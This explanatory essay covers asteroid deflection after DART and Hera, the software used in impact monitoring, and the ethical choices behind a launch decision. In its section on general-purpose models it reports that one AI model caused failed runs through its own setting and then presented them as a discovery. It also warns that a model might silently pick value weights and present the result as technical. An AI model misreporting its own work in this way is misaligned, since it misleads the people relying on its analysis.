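Before the impact, Dimorphos went round Didymos once every 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in that period. *New Post-DART Collision Period for the Didymos System* (2023) reports a change of 33.0 ± 0.3 minutes. Astronomers measured the change with radar and by timing the dips in brightness when one asteroid passed in front of the other or cast a shadow on it. NASA chose a pair of asteroids because a change in a single asteroid's much longer orbit around the Sun would have been far harder to detect.

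DART shortened the asteroid's orbit by 27 times the 73-second threshold for success. But even if the impact had thrown off no rock, the spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened the orbit by roughly ten minutes. Meeting the threshold could show that the strike had worked, but it was not a demanding test of anyone's predictions.

The momentum enhancement factor, beta, is more informative and can be roughly estimated from the change in orbital period. The 33-minute change is 4.6% of the original period. By the rule used earlier for orbits around the Sun, the speed change is a third of that, or about 1.5%. Dimorphos was moving at about 17.6 cm/s, so its speed changed by 2.7 mm/s. With an estimated mass of 4.3 billion kg, it gained about 11.6 million kg·m/s of momentum. The spacecraft brought 3.6 million, so beta is about 3.3.

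In a fuller analysis that allows for the angle of the strike, the DART team estimated beta at about 3.6, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. The ejected rock therefore contributed more than twice as much push as the spacecraft did.

That small uncertainty depends on an assumption about the mass of Dimorphos, which DART did not measure. *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* estimates the mass by assuming that Dimorphos is as dense as Didymos, about 2,400 kg/m³, and warns that the uncertainty is difficult to quantify. Beta rises in proportion to the assumed density. At 1,500 kg/m³, the same orbit change would mean a beta of about 2.2, and at 3,300 kg/m³, about 5.

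Predictions before the impact also varied widely. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (2023) cites simulations with a beta as high as five or six, depending on the strength of the asteroid's material and other conditions, and an orbit change of more than 40 minutes. The actual change fell within the predicted range of about ten to more than 40 minutes. That range was acceptable for an experiment, but with a real threat, a fourfold uncertainty in the push could mean that the asteroid hits a different country instead of missing Earth.

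The push was also small in absolute terms. If Dimorphos had been on its own and heading for Earth, a speed change of 2.7 mm/s along its direction of motion would have taken about 25 years to shift it by one Earth radius. Deflecting an asteroid of this size discovered ten years before impact would take several DARTs or a much heavier one.

Other effects were harder to predict or measure. *New Post-DART Collision Period for the Didymos System* reports evidence that the orbit of Dimorphos kept shrinking after the impact. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) finds that the impact also changed the spin of Didymos, although the spacecraft hit only Dimorphos.

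DART also slightly changed the pair's path around the Sun. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) explains that only ejected rock that escapes from both asteroids adds to this push, so the beta for the pair can't be higher than the beta for Dimorphos alone. A maximum beta of 3.6 and the combined mass of both asteroids give a speed change of at most about 0.02 mm/s, which would move the pair roughly 20 km in ten years. Astronomers look for this effect by timing the moments when Didymos blocks the light of a star. They recorded 20 of these events between June 2022 and March 2023, and expected five more opportunities in the first half of 2027.

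DART was not required to measure this change, although it is the kind that would protect Earth from an asteroid. *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the Didymos System* (2022) reports an earlier finding that the impact could not put the asteroids on course for Earth, so even a badly wrong prediction would have endangered nobody.

### What Hera found

Four years after the impact, scientists still disagreed about what it had done to Dimorphos. Telescopes could measure the asteroid's orbit but not its shape. The impact might have left a crater, reshaped the whole asteroid, or changed it very little. ESA's Hera spacecraft arrived in late 2026 and sent back the first close-up pictures.

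DART's effects on Dimorphos surprised the Hera team, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). The side that DART hit is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid, while the boulder fields elsewhere look the same as they did in 2022. Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting it and its larger companion, Didymos. Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, adds that the middle of the crater appears to contain a cigar-shaped structure.

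These findings would matter for a second strike. A deflection plan might well use several impactors in case the first push is too weak. After the first hit, the next spacecraft could encounter a target with a new shape and an unpredictable spin, surrounded by loose rock. Hera's team must account for the boulders as the spacecraft moves closer. DART's engineers prepared SMART Nav for one undiscovered moonlet, but DART never had to steer toward an asteroid that another spacecraft had already hit.

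If Dimorphos had been a real threat, the boulders would probably have been a lesser problem, because most are well below the 10-metre size at which SMPAG considers an impact worth a warning. But a stronger blow, or a weaker asteroid, could release larger pieces.

Hera should also settle some of the questions about beta. Its measurements should give a much better estimate of Dimorphos's density, and in January 2027 it is due to release two small satellites, Juventas and Milani, to study the asteroid's interior and the surrounding dust. The results will help scientists correct their models for this asteroid, but it is less clear how well those models will apply to others.

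### Nuclear deflection

Nuclear deflection remains untested, and scientists' knowledge of it comes from computer models and laboratory work on small samples. X-rays from the explosion would vaporise the asteroid's surface, pushing the asteroid.

The size of the push depends heavily on the material. Furnish, in *High energy density soft X-ray momentum coupling to comet analogs*, calculated how much momentum X-rays would give to water ice and to a mixture of ice and the mineral olivine. For the same energy, the push was about ten times as strong as on meteorite samples that stand in for rocky asteroids. A mission designer who was wrong about the surface material could therefore be wrong about the push by a similar factor.

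An asteroid's shape also affects which way a blast pushes it. Vapour leaves each patch of ground roughly at right angles to the surface. On a sphere the sideways pushes cancel out, but on a lumpy asteroid they may not, which can send it in an unexpected direction. *Asteroid defense hits a lump in the road* (Rummler, 2026) announced a finding from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that an asteroid's shape changes where the blast must be aimed, and that for an irregular one the choice of spot could make a huge difference.

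The announcement was based on *Efficient computation of vapor ejecta over asteroid geometries during pulsed energy deflection*, a paper in *Icarus* by Nathan Moore and colleagues (Gough, 2026, *Asteroids' Oddball Shapes Make Deflecting Them Challenging*). Most earlier models assumed a spherical asteroid because real shapes took too long to compute. Moore's team wrote an algorithm that is more than 1,600 times faster and used it to predict how three real asteroids, Bennu, Itokawa and Golevka, would respond to explosions at different distances. The paper describes the surface shape as critical and "often unknown", which is a strong argument for sending a reconnaissance mission before a nuclear one, if there is time.

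The speed of the calculation matters because engineers learned to trust SMART Nav by running it thousands of times. The Spider's Web article *Czy bombą atomową można rozbić planetoidę?* (2026) describes a simulation of a nuclear explosion near an asteroid 160 metres across that took 59 days on 1,680 processors. Ten thousand such runs on the same machine would take about 1,600 years. Moore's algorithm makes many runs much more practical, but it calculates the push from the vapour, and a full prediction must also cover whether the asteroid breaks apart.

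Exploding the device inside the asteroid would give a stronger push but make steering much harder. The Chinese study that Tomaswick describes simulated a 3-megaton device and an asteroid a kilometre wide. In a shallow crater, the explosion changed the asteroid's speed by 9.2 cm/s. In a crater 30 metres deep, which earlier impactors would have to dig, the change was at least 30 cm/s. Either change would move the asteroid by one Earth radius in about a year, if the estimates are right and the asteroid stays in one piece.

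In the simpler version, the warhead would have to survive high-speed debris and explode at the right microsecond. Digging the deeper crater might require two projectiles to hit the same spot in succession before the device entered it. DART's aim was accurate enough to make this conceivable, but DART approached an undisturbed asteroid, and Hera's pictures suggest that the later spacecraft in such a sequence would approach one already disturbed by the earlier impacts.

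### What a real threat would add

A real threat could be a different kind of asteroid from Dimorphos, which is stony and seems to be a loose pile of rubble, with perhaps 30% of its volume empty. A solid asteroid, or one made of carbon-rich or metallic material, could throw off much more or much less debris, and one impact can't show how much beta would vary. That variation matters for the American benchmark that a mission must be substantially more likely to help than to harm. If planners expected a beta of 5 and got 2.2, the asteroid would move less than half as far as they intended and might still hit Earth somewhere else along the risk corridor.

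The approach could also be faster, since DART's speed of 6.1 km/s is below the typical range for a kinetic impactor, 10 to 30 km/s. At three times DART's speed, a spacecraft that detected its target from the same distance would have a third of the time to correct its course, and with the same thrusters it could move only a ninth as far sideways. It would probably need stronger thrusters or a sharper camera. A lone asteroid would have no larger neighbour to confuse with the target, but the spacecraft would also have no brighter object to aim at early in the approach.

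*Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* concludes that a reconnaissance mission is not essential before hitting an asteroid less than a kilometre across. This seems right as far as steering goes, since DART hit an asteroid that nobody had seen up close. The paper adds that reconnaissance would make the outcome easier to predict. In a real deflection, predicting the outcome matters at least as much as hitting the target, because a strike with an unpredictable outcome may be worse than waiting.

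The largest difference is in the decision to strike. People chose Dimorphos as the target and an impactor as the method, and they launched the spacecraft ten months before SMART Nav took over. Mistakes with this target would be harmless, so no government had to accept a risk to its own people or weigh a 10% chance of disaster against the danger of making things worse. The software started with the instruction to hit Dimorphos. Rehm describes how it found the asteroid, predicted the miss and corrected the course, but mentions no step at which it could have called off the strike.

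## What does AI already do in planetary defense?

Planetary defense relies heavily on automation but only slightly on AI in the modern sense. Physics-based programs calculate impact probabilities and likely damage. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a person wrote, helps with narrower jobs such as sorting new discoveries. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, do well on some tests of space mission planning. There appears to be no published test of these models on a deflection decision or in an asteroid impact exercise, though a brief search could have missed one.

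### Calculating orbits and damage

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has run an automatic impact monitor called Sentry since 2002. According to *Dozens of virtual impactor orbits eliminated* (2020), Sentry recalculates orbits, close approaches and impact probabilities every day. In April 2020 its risk table listed 1,004 asteroids, 97% of which had been observed over a span of less than 47 days. Most were therefore listed because astronomers knew too little about them, and more data usually takes such asteroids off the list. The paper describes a project that ruled out dozens of possible impacts by searching a telescope camera's archive.

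Sentry needs a reasonable estimate of an asteroid's orbit, which isn't available for a newly discovered one. A separate program at the laboratory, Scout, covers the first hours after discovery. It tries many combinations of distance and speed that fit the few observations so far, and flags the asteroid if some of them lead to an impact with Earth.

Europe has two monitors, ESA's Aegis and the Italian CLOMON2, so there were three separate estimates for 2024 YR4. *NEOForCE* (Vavilov, 2025) presents another independent system, which finds the smallest change to an asteroid's orbit that would cause a collision and uses it to estimate the collision's probability. In a test on five asteroids, the system found nearly all the possible impacts that NASA's newer system, Sentry-II, had listed with a probability above one in ten million.

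None of this is machine learning. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* describes the method behind Sentry-II as a slight modification of least squares, a curve-fitting technique from the early nineteenth century. Physicists know the laws of motion so well that a program has little to gain by learning them from examples. Most of the uncertainty comes from the observations, and the software can calculate how large it is.

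NASA's Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk model (PAIR) simulates the damage an asteroid could do, much as Sentry simulates its possible orbits. It picks a size, density, strength, speed and angle of entry that fit what astronomers know, then calculates where the asteroid would break up, how far the blast, heat or tsunami would reach, and how many people live in that area. Repeating this millions of times with different values gives a range of possible casualties, with a probability for each part of the range. This is much more useful than a single estimate because it shows the uncertainty. When 2024 YR4 was estimated to be 40 to 90 metres across, its mass was uncertain by a factor of about 11 even if its density was known, and a calculation for a 60-metre asteroid would not have shown that.

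### Sorting new discoveries

Machine learning is more useful in telescope surveys, which train neural networks to separate real moving objects from satellite trails, camera flaws and other false detections. Astronomers must then choose which of the real objects to observe again before they fade or move out of range.

*A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (Singh, Jurić and Ivezić, 2026) describes how newly detected objects are currently chosen for follow-up. A survey reports two to four positions for an object from one night, too few to determine its distance, so a small asteroid nearby can look just like a large one far away. A program called digest2 gives each object a score from 0 to 100. Those that score at least 65 normally go on a public list for other telescopes to follow up, subject to review by the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house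 for asteroid observations.

The list currently gains 5 to 27 candidates a night. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile could add about 129 more a night, according to a simulation that Singh and colleagues cite, but only 8.3% of those, or about 11, would be near-Earth objects.

Their replacement, pneo, considers every distance and speed that fits the observations. For each, it looks up how many such objects a model of the Solar System contains, then calculates:

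probability of an NEO = expected number of matching NEOs ÷ expected number of all matching objects

The sum has to give distant possibilities more weight. At twice the distance, the same patch of sky covers four times the area, and the same range of apparent motion covers four times the range of sideways velocities, so there is 16 times as much room for possible objects. The older program leaves this factor out, so it overestimates the chance that an object is nearby, which causes most of its false alarms.

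In simulations of Rubin's observations, 96% of the objects pneo selected were near-Earth objects, compared with 48% for digest2, when both caught the same share of the real ones. (The 8.3% comes from a different simulation, so it can't be compared directly with the 48%.) The improvement was much smaller on real discoveries from the current list, where the share of near-Earth objects in pneo's selection was 1.14 times that in digest2's. On early Rubin data, it was 1.4 to 1.7 times as high. Singh and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with fainter objects, which seems likely, but the doubling has so far been found only in simulations.

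The Solar System model that pneo borrowed from digest2 left out very small asteroids, so pneo could give no answer for 11 of 499 real discoveries until Singh and colleagues extended the model to cover such asteroids. All 11 were near-Earth objects, typically moving fast across the sky. Even with this fix, pneo can give a 100% probability that an object is near Earth when it is actually more than 100 times as far from us as the Sun.

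Strictly speaking, pneo is a statistical calculation and not machine learning, since nobody trained it on examples. In *Explainable Deep-Learning Based Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Classification Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Baimam Boukar used a NASA dataset of 958,524 asteroids to train a neural network to pick out the "potentially hazardous" ones. The network was 99% accurate, but a program that called every asteroid harmless would have scored 99.8%, because only 413 of the 187,721 asteroids in the test were hazardous. The network missed 92 of those and raised 1,021 false alarms, so about three in four of its warnings were wrong.

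The network also seems unnecessary. Astronomers define a potentially hazardous asteroid by its absolute magnitude and how close its orbit comes to Earth's. The network's inputs included both numbers, so a short formula should have classified the asteroids almost perfectly.

### Choosing a deflection method

*The Deflector Selector* used machine learning for a task closer to a real decision, predicting whether a given method would deflect an asteroid. Nesvold and colleagues simulated deflecting each of 6 million Earth-bound asteroids with a nuclear device, a kinetic impactor and a gravity tractor. The simulations took about 40 hours on 100 processor cores. They trained a program on 80% of the results and tested it on the rest. The program made its predictions in seconds, and about 93% of them were correct.

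Inside Science's *Stopping Armageddon With Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that none of the three methods would have worked in about a quarter of the simulated cases. The paper reports that all three methods failed in 49% of cases for a population with more realistic orbits. In that population, the nuclear device succeeded in 49% of cases, the kinetic impactor in 47% and the gravity tractor in 33%.

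These figures depend on harsh assumptions. Each attempt used one rocket, the simulation covered only the last 15 years before impact, and the simulated telescope could not see very faint objects. The size of an asteroid's orbit affected the outcome more than anything else, probably because it largely determined how early the telescope found the asteroid. A better telescope is the obvious remedy for many of the failures, whichever deflection method agencies prefer.

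DART has since cast doubt on another of the assumptions. For one test, Nesvold's team assumed that a loose pile of rubble would have a beta close to zero, meaning that a kinetic impactor would barely push it, and the impactor's success rate fell to 18%. But Dimorphos seems to be such a pile, and DART's beta there was about 3.6. If the simulations were wrong about rubble piles, the trained program would repeat the mistake, and its 93% accuracy could not have revealed this because it measured agreement with the simulations.

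### Spacecraft that survey asteroids on their own

Better measurements of real asteroids would help with this, and engineers want the spacecraft that collect them to operate more independently. Other spacecraft already make some decisions on their own. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, cites Mars rovers that steer themselves around obstacles and Starlink satellites that increasingly rely on automated systems to avoid collisions.

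*Enabling Tomorrow's Planetary Defence and Space Resource Economy* (Soldini, Abell and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar around asteroids. The team's project, REMORA, is developing software that would let small, cheap spacecraft navigate and plan their own paths, partly with machine learning. It is due by the end of January 2028. By about 2031 the team hopes to have a mission concept for six spacecraft to each visit a different asteroid. For now, the team is preparing to test the software in Liverpool on an extremely flat floor, where vehicles float on a cushion of air.

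This would be full autonomy, but with low stakes. If a survey craft chooses a bad path, the project loses a small spacecraft and some data, but the asteroid's orbit doesn't change.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models could in principle do more of the work between a warning and a mission, because they can read reports, write programs and run existing software. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) tested them on seven families of space mission planning tasks and used software to check whether each plan was feasible and score its value. The best agents scored close to or above conventional planning software on several families. Weaker agents often failed to produce a valid plan of much value, and even strong ones did worse on tasks that involved geometry or a lot of design.

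The successful agents wrote their own planning programs, compared the results with feedback from the checking software, and kept the best plan that passed. A good engineer would work the same way, but this method requires something reliable to check against. A trusted physics simulation can check a trajectory, but a plan to deflect a real asteroid also depends on beta, and no checker can supply the right value before the strike.

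Other tests are further from planetary defense. *AstroMind* (2026) asks language models to infer what a spacecraft is trying to do and why. In *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (2025), models steered one spacecraft in pursuit of another in a video game with fairly realistic orbits. The control program described the situation in text and reported a failure if it couldn't find a command in the model's reply.

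The best evidence about judgement comes from outside space research. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That includes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of overall AI ability.

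Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report on an earlier round, published in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The leading models at that point, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. In planetary defense, an agent might similarly run thousands of impact simulations, find that a fifth of them fail to finish for irregular asteroids,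 and report that irregular asteroids are likely to break apart.

Epoch's tasks were not about asteroids, and the models are improving quickly. By October Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. These particular weaknesses may well be gone in a year. But today a specialist would still need to check an agent's analysis of a deflection mission carefully, including its main conclusions.

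### How much these systems decide

| Software | What it produces | Delegation level | What would change if it made recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, Scout, Aegis and CLOMON2 | Impact probabilities | 1 | Very little, since the thresholds for a warning are already numbers |
| PAIR | A range of casualties and damage | 1 | Someone would have to tell it how much risk justifies acting |
| digest2 | A list of objects to observe again | 3 | Nothing; it already goes further than recommending |
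| *The Deflector Selector* | Methods likely to work | 2, for research funding | For a real mission, it would have to consider cost, law and the state of the hardware |
| REMORA (planned) | A path around an asteroid | 4, for navigation | Nothing |
| General-purpose agents | Mission plans, in tests | 1 | They would choose the assumptions as well as do the calculations |

The digest2 program has more influence than its job suggests. An object that scores 65 normally goes on the list unless a person intervenes, which is level 3. Listing the wrong object wastes a little telescope time, and astronomers soon discover the error, but a real near-Earth object left off the list may not be observed again for years, and then nobody learns that the score was wrong.

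If AI moved from calculating to recommending, Sentry and PAIR could keep producing the same numbers, but the work that people now do between those programs would change. When SMPAG's members chose to wait on 2024 YR4, for example, they weighed an impact probability and a range of sizes against their own written rule. An AI at level 2 would have had to combine the same information and advise them either to follow the rule or to wait. A general-purpose agent is the most likely candidate for that job, because it could read all the reports and run the other programs itself. Its advice would be harder to check than an impact probability, which another centre can calculate independently from the same observations.

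## Which parts of the decision are calculations and which are value judgements?

Choosing when to launch is mostly a calculation once someone has decided whose losses count and how much risk is acceptable. Those two decisions are value judgements, and changing either can change the best choice from launching now to waiting.

### What waiting is worth

The theory of option value comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that uncertainty can be a reason to limit a project with environmental costs. Claude Henry developed a similar idea the same year.

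The usual example is a forest that a planner could clear for farming. In the version in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and the planner leaves the forest alone for now. A planner who finds out before making the later choice will keep a valuable forest and clear the other kind, for an average of 230. A planner who has to make the later choice without finding out should keep the forest, for an average of 190. Finding out is therefore worth 40. The planner could also clear the forest at once, which in the OECD's example is worth more than keeping it for good but less than waiting to find out. In general, for a planner who holds off at first:

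option value = average result if you learn before choosing − best average result if you don't

The option value of waiting for new information can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore the information. Fisher (1997) proves this in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* and adds that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the planner learns something. The result doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk.

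Asteroids fit this theory well in one way, because further observations should eventually show whether an asteroid will hit. But an asteroid gets harder to deflect with time, while the forest will still be there next year. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions but can't undo the warming either. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense*, drawing on a 2017 exercise, finds that an earlier mission is more likely to be a response to a false alarm, while a later one costs more and has worse consequences if it fails.

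Decision-makers may not be able to wait for certainty. In *The Near-Earth Object (NEO) Protocol* (2006), the Apollo 9 astronaut Schweickart warned that the last chance to deflect an asteroid could come while the odds of impact are still one in ten or lower.

The NITEP benchmark on waiting is whether delay would substantially reduce the chance of success. This accounts for the harm of delay but not its benefits, and a sensible decision needs to consider both.

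### An invented example

Suppose an asteroid has a 20% chance of hitting Earth and a deflection mission costs $0.8 billion. A mission launched now has a 90% chance of success. If we wait, we will learn whether the asteroid will hit, but the chance of success will fall to 60%. Let D be the damage from an impact, in billions of dollars.

If officials launch now, they certainly pay for the mission, and there is a 20% × 10% = 2% chance that the asteroid hits anyway. If they wait, they pay for a mission only if the asteroid is on course to hit, and that mission fails 40% of the time. The average costs are:

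launching now: 0.8 + 0.02D

waiting: 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.4D) = 0.16 + 0.08D

Waiting saves $0.64 billion on average, because there is an 80% chance that the mission will turn out to be unnecessary. But it also adds 0.06D in expected damage, where D is the damage an impact would cause. Launching now is therefore better if D is more than about $10.7 billion. If D is less than that, officials should wait, and if it is less than about $1.3 billion, they shouldn't launch even if the asteroid is certain to hit.

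The benchmarks lead to a different answer over much of this range. The asteroid passes the 10% threshold, a fall from 90% to 60% is surely substantial, and the economic benchmark requires only that the damage exceed the cost of the mission. Under the benchmarks, officials could consider launching now for an impact that would do $2 billion of damage, although by this calculation they should wait unless it would do more than five times as much.

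The Aerospace Corporation notes that a typical threat might allow more than one launch. If a failed early mission left time for a second attempt with a 60% chance of success, the threshold would fall to about $9.1 billion, assuming the cause of the first failure didn't affect the second attempt.

The mission could also make things worse by turning a miss into a hit. Call the chance of this q. Only the early mission runs this risk, since officials who wait will launch only at an asteroid that is already going to hit. This adds 0.8 × q × D to the cost of launching now, and the threshold rises quickly:

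| Chance that a mission turns a miss into a hit | Launch now if the damage would exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10.7 billion |
| 1% | $12.3 billion |
| 5% | $32 billion |
| 7% | $160 billion |
| 7.5% or more | Never; waiting is always better |

At 7.5%, launching now has an 18% chance of preventing an impact and a 6% chance of causing one. It is three times as likely to help as to harm, so it might well pass the NITEP test of being "substantially more likely" to lower the probability of impact. But waiting is better, no matter how great the damage. The test compares launching with doing nothing, but the real alternative may be launching later.

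A spreadsheet can do all of these calculations. The difficult part is estimating the inputs, such as the 60% and q, which depend on the asteroid's mass, its beta and the positions of any keyholes. AI could help a lot with these estimates by running more simulations than people have time to set up. But no simulation can fully determine D, because D depends on what people decide to count as damage.

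### Whose losses count

Suppose the imaginary asteroid would do $6 billion of damage in the United States and $30 billion in other countries. With the same observations and the same spacecraft, officials should wait if only American losses count (D is 6) but launch now if everyone's losses count (D is 36).

International law seems to allow the NITEP benchmarks to count only American losses. According to a legal summary from SMPAG (2021), a country has a duty to try to protect its own people from catastrophe, within its means, but no duty to help other countries to any particular degree. Kendal and colleagues instead propose that the first priority of planetary defense should be "the preservation of all human life, without discrimination".

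That principle is attractive but vague. It could mean minimizing total deaths, or that nobody should have to bear extra risk for somebody else's benefit. Kendal and colleagues also want to protect other living things where this doesn't conflict with saving human lives. Taken literally, that would justify any amount of damage to an ocean ecosystem to reduce the risk to human life very slightly.

Measuring losses in money also involves a value judgement. The same explosion would destroy property worth less in a poor city than in a rich one, so a calculation based on property would give poor cities less protection. Adding deaths to the total requires putting a price on a life. The NITEP benchmarks don't require one because they use separate tests for deaths and costs, and a threat counts as serious if it meets either. That works for deciding whether a threat is serious, but not for comparing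 a mission that saves more lives with one that prevents more damage.

### Moving the danger to someone else

Even a perfectly fair count of losses doesn't settle who should bear them. If a deflection falls short because a kinetic impact is too weak or a gravity tractor breaks down halfway, the asteroid can hit a different country instead. *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation* (Schweickart, 2008) concludes that "risk shifting is an inseparable element of risk elimination".

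*Even If We Can Stop a Dangerous Asteroid* (Bartels, 2019) describes a 2019 planetary defense exercise in which an imaginary asteroid threatened Denver. In the exercise, space agencies launched six spacecraft at the asteroid. Three never reached it, and one broke it into pieces. The mission saved Denver, but a smaller piece destroyed New York City.

Planners can choose which way to move the impact point by speeding the asteroid up or slowing it down. That choice determines which countries are in danger if the mission falls short. In *Deflecting Killer Asteroid Could Be Geopolitical Nightmare* (Wall, 2013), Schweickart calls this one of many very hard political questions. Kendal and colleagues quote the astronomer David Morrison, who says that "different nations might have very different opinions about where it should be aimed".

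The problem is probably worst for fairly small asteroids, which are also the most likely threats. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, points out that a small impact could devastate one country and leave its neighbours almost untouched. If an asteroid were big enough to cause a global disaster, every country would want it to miss, and exactly where it landed would matter much less.

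An early launch makes the ethical choice less stark. Schweickart expects governments to usually have to decide 10 to 15 years ahead, when the possible impact points may still stretch across many countries. A weak push might then raise one country's risk from 1% to 2% while lowering everyone else's. The country whose risk doubled might object, but this is easier to defend than sending an asteroid from one known city to another.

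### Harm done and harm allowed

Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Kendal and colleagues apply this to asteroids. On one view, a country that leaves an asteroid alone is not responsible for where it lands, because the country didn't create the threat. But if the country tries to deflect the asteroid and it lands somewhere else, the country is to blame. On another view, countries that can deflect an asteroid have a duty to protect those that can't. Kendal and colleagues also describe a third view, that being in an asteroid's path is bad luck and that helping is generous but optional.

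The law currently favours doing nothing. Schweickart's 2006 paper says that touching an asteroid turns "an act of God" into "an act of humankind", and predicts that no country would take this on without a prior agreement protecting it from legal claims. SMPAG's legal experts conclude that if a mission moved an impact from one country to another, the country that launched it would ordinarily have to pay for the damage, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A country that never launched would owe nothing under this rule. The experts note one complication, that the asteroid would do the damage and the spacecraft would only be an indirect cause.

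International law is also inconsistent about what matters. SMPAG's experts discuss three excuses for a mission that would otherwise be illegal, such as one using a nuclear device: distress, necessity and consent. Distress doesn't excuse a mission that endangers more lives than it may save, so this test compares total numbers of lives. Necessity doesn't excuse a mission that seriously harms another country's essential interests, which could rule out a mission even if far more lives were saved than lost. Consent applies to each country separately. A country that asks for the mission or takes part in it gives up its right to object, but one that opposes it or stays silent can still complain. An AI instructed to obey international law would therefore still face some of the same moral disagreement.

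In the invented example, if q is 1%, launching now leaves a 2% chance that the mission fails to stop an impact and adds a 0.8% chance that it causes one. Waiting leaves an 8% chance of an impact. Launching now therefore cuts the total risk by almost two-thirds, and it is worth doing if an impact would cause more than $12.3 billion in damage. If people count harm that the mission causes as five times as bad as harm it fails to prevent, that threshold rises to $32 billion. If they count it as seven and a half times as bad, waiting is better however large the damage would be.

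No measurement can determine that multiplier. There is a decent case for setting it above one, because the people newly at risk never agreed to be, and because countries might stop cooperating if any of them could redirect a disaster onto another. But the distinction between acting and not acting seems weaker here than in most emergencies, because a government with years of warning and a working spacecraft would have to decide, repeatedly and on the record, not to launch it.

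### How much to pay for safety

Comparing average costs means treating a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a larger chance of a smaller one, which people often don't do. Suppose an impact would do $9 billion of damage in the first version of the example, where there is no chance of turning a miss into a hit. Waiting costs $0.88 billion on average and launching now costs $0.98 billion, so waiting is cheaper. But waiting leaves an 8% chance of disaster, while launching leaves only 2%. Many governments would gladly pay an extra $100 million on average to make a disaster four times less likely, and that would not be irrational.

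The difference matters more for bigger asteroids. Morrison argues that the average number of deaths per year from impacts means little to most people, because the number is zero in almost every year and could be enormous in a very rare one. He adds that the rest of the world can send help after a local disaster, but there may be nobody able to help after a global one. A single impact that kills a billion people could therefore be much worse than a thousand separate impacts that kill a million each, although the totals are equal.

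Nobody has established how much protection the public wants, and whether asteroid surveys look like a success depends on which disaster a person cares about. In 2005 Morrison wrote that astronomers could already largely reassure people who feared extinction, and were more than halfway to reassuring those who feared the collapse of civilisation. For people worried about smaller impacts, the surveys were less than 1% complete.

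### What an AI would need to be told

An AI that recommended a mission, or chose one, would need answers to at least these questions:

- Do foreign deaths count as much as domestic ones?
- How should it compare lives with money?
- Is causing an impact worse than failing to prevent one, and by how much?
- May a mission endanger a country that was previously safe, and must that country agree?
- How much extra is it worth paying to avoid the worst outcomes?
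- How far into the future should it look for later impacts?
- Do animals and ecosystems count?

Leaving out even one answer can reverse the decision. In another invented case, an asteroid will hit country A unless it is deflected. Speeding it up has a 90% chance of making it miss Earth, but if the push falls short, the asteroid will land in country B and kill 100,000 people. Slowing it down has an 80% chance of making it miss, but if that fails, it will land in a thinly populated part of A and kill 1,000.

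| Stated goal | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The highest chance of missing Earth | Speed it up | 90% against 80% |
| The fewest expected deaths in A | Speed it up | None against 200 |
| The fewest expected deaths anywhere | Slow it down | 200 against 10,000 |
| No danger to a country that was safe | Slow it down | Speeding it up endangers B |

The first goal gives B a one in ten chance of losing 100,000 people, even though it sounds the most neutral and resembles the NITEP test, which considers only the overall probability of impact. An AI that chose this goal would have calculated correctly and followed its instructions exactly.

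People who use an incomplete rule can often fill the gaps. The National Science and Technology Council expects them to, since its report says that feasibility and simple cost-benefit analysis will not be the only basis for a launch decision. A US official reading the benchmarks would know without being told to avoid causing an asteroid to hit Canada, but a program that treated the benchmarks as its complete goal would have no reason to avoid it.

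A general-purpose AI model would probably notice this gap too, because it has learned a great deal about what people value from human writing. But if nobody has said how much worse it is to cause an impact than to allow one, the model must either ask for a figure or choose one itself. In the earlier example, using a multiplier of five instead of one could decide whether the mission launches. A model might choose either without anyone's approval, and its recommendation could look like a purely technical finding.

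### Whether a written goal is an advantage

Having to state the goal could also make governments more honest about the decision. If a government writes down how it weighs foreign lives or newly created risks, other governments can read the figures and object. Analysts can apply the same goal to thousands of hypothetical asteroids and see which countries regularly fare worse. A politician, by contrast, may give one reason in public and act on another, and nobody can rerun that decision with a different country in the corridor.

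Schweickart's 2006 paper suggests a way to do this, based on NASA's "Mission Rules". Before every human spaceflight, NASA staff worked through the possible failures and agreed on a response to each, sometimes after months of argument, so that they could act immediately during the mission. Schweickart wants countries to agree in the same way on criteria for deflecting asteroids, before they know which of them a real asteroid will threaten. A government that doesn't yet know whether it will be country A or country B has good reason to choose a rule that is fair to both.

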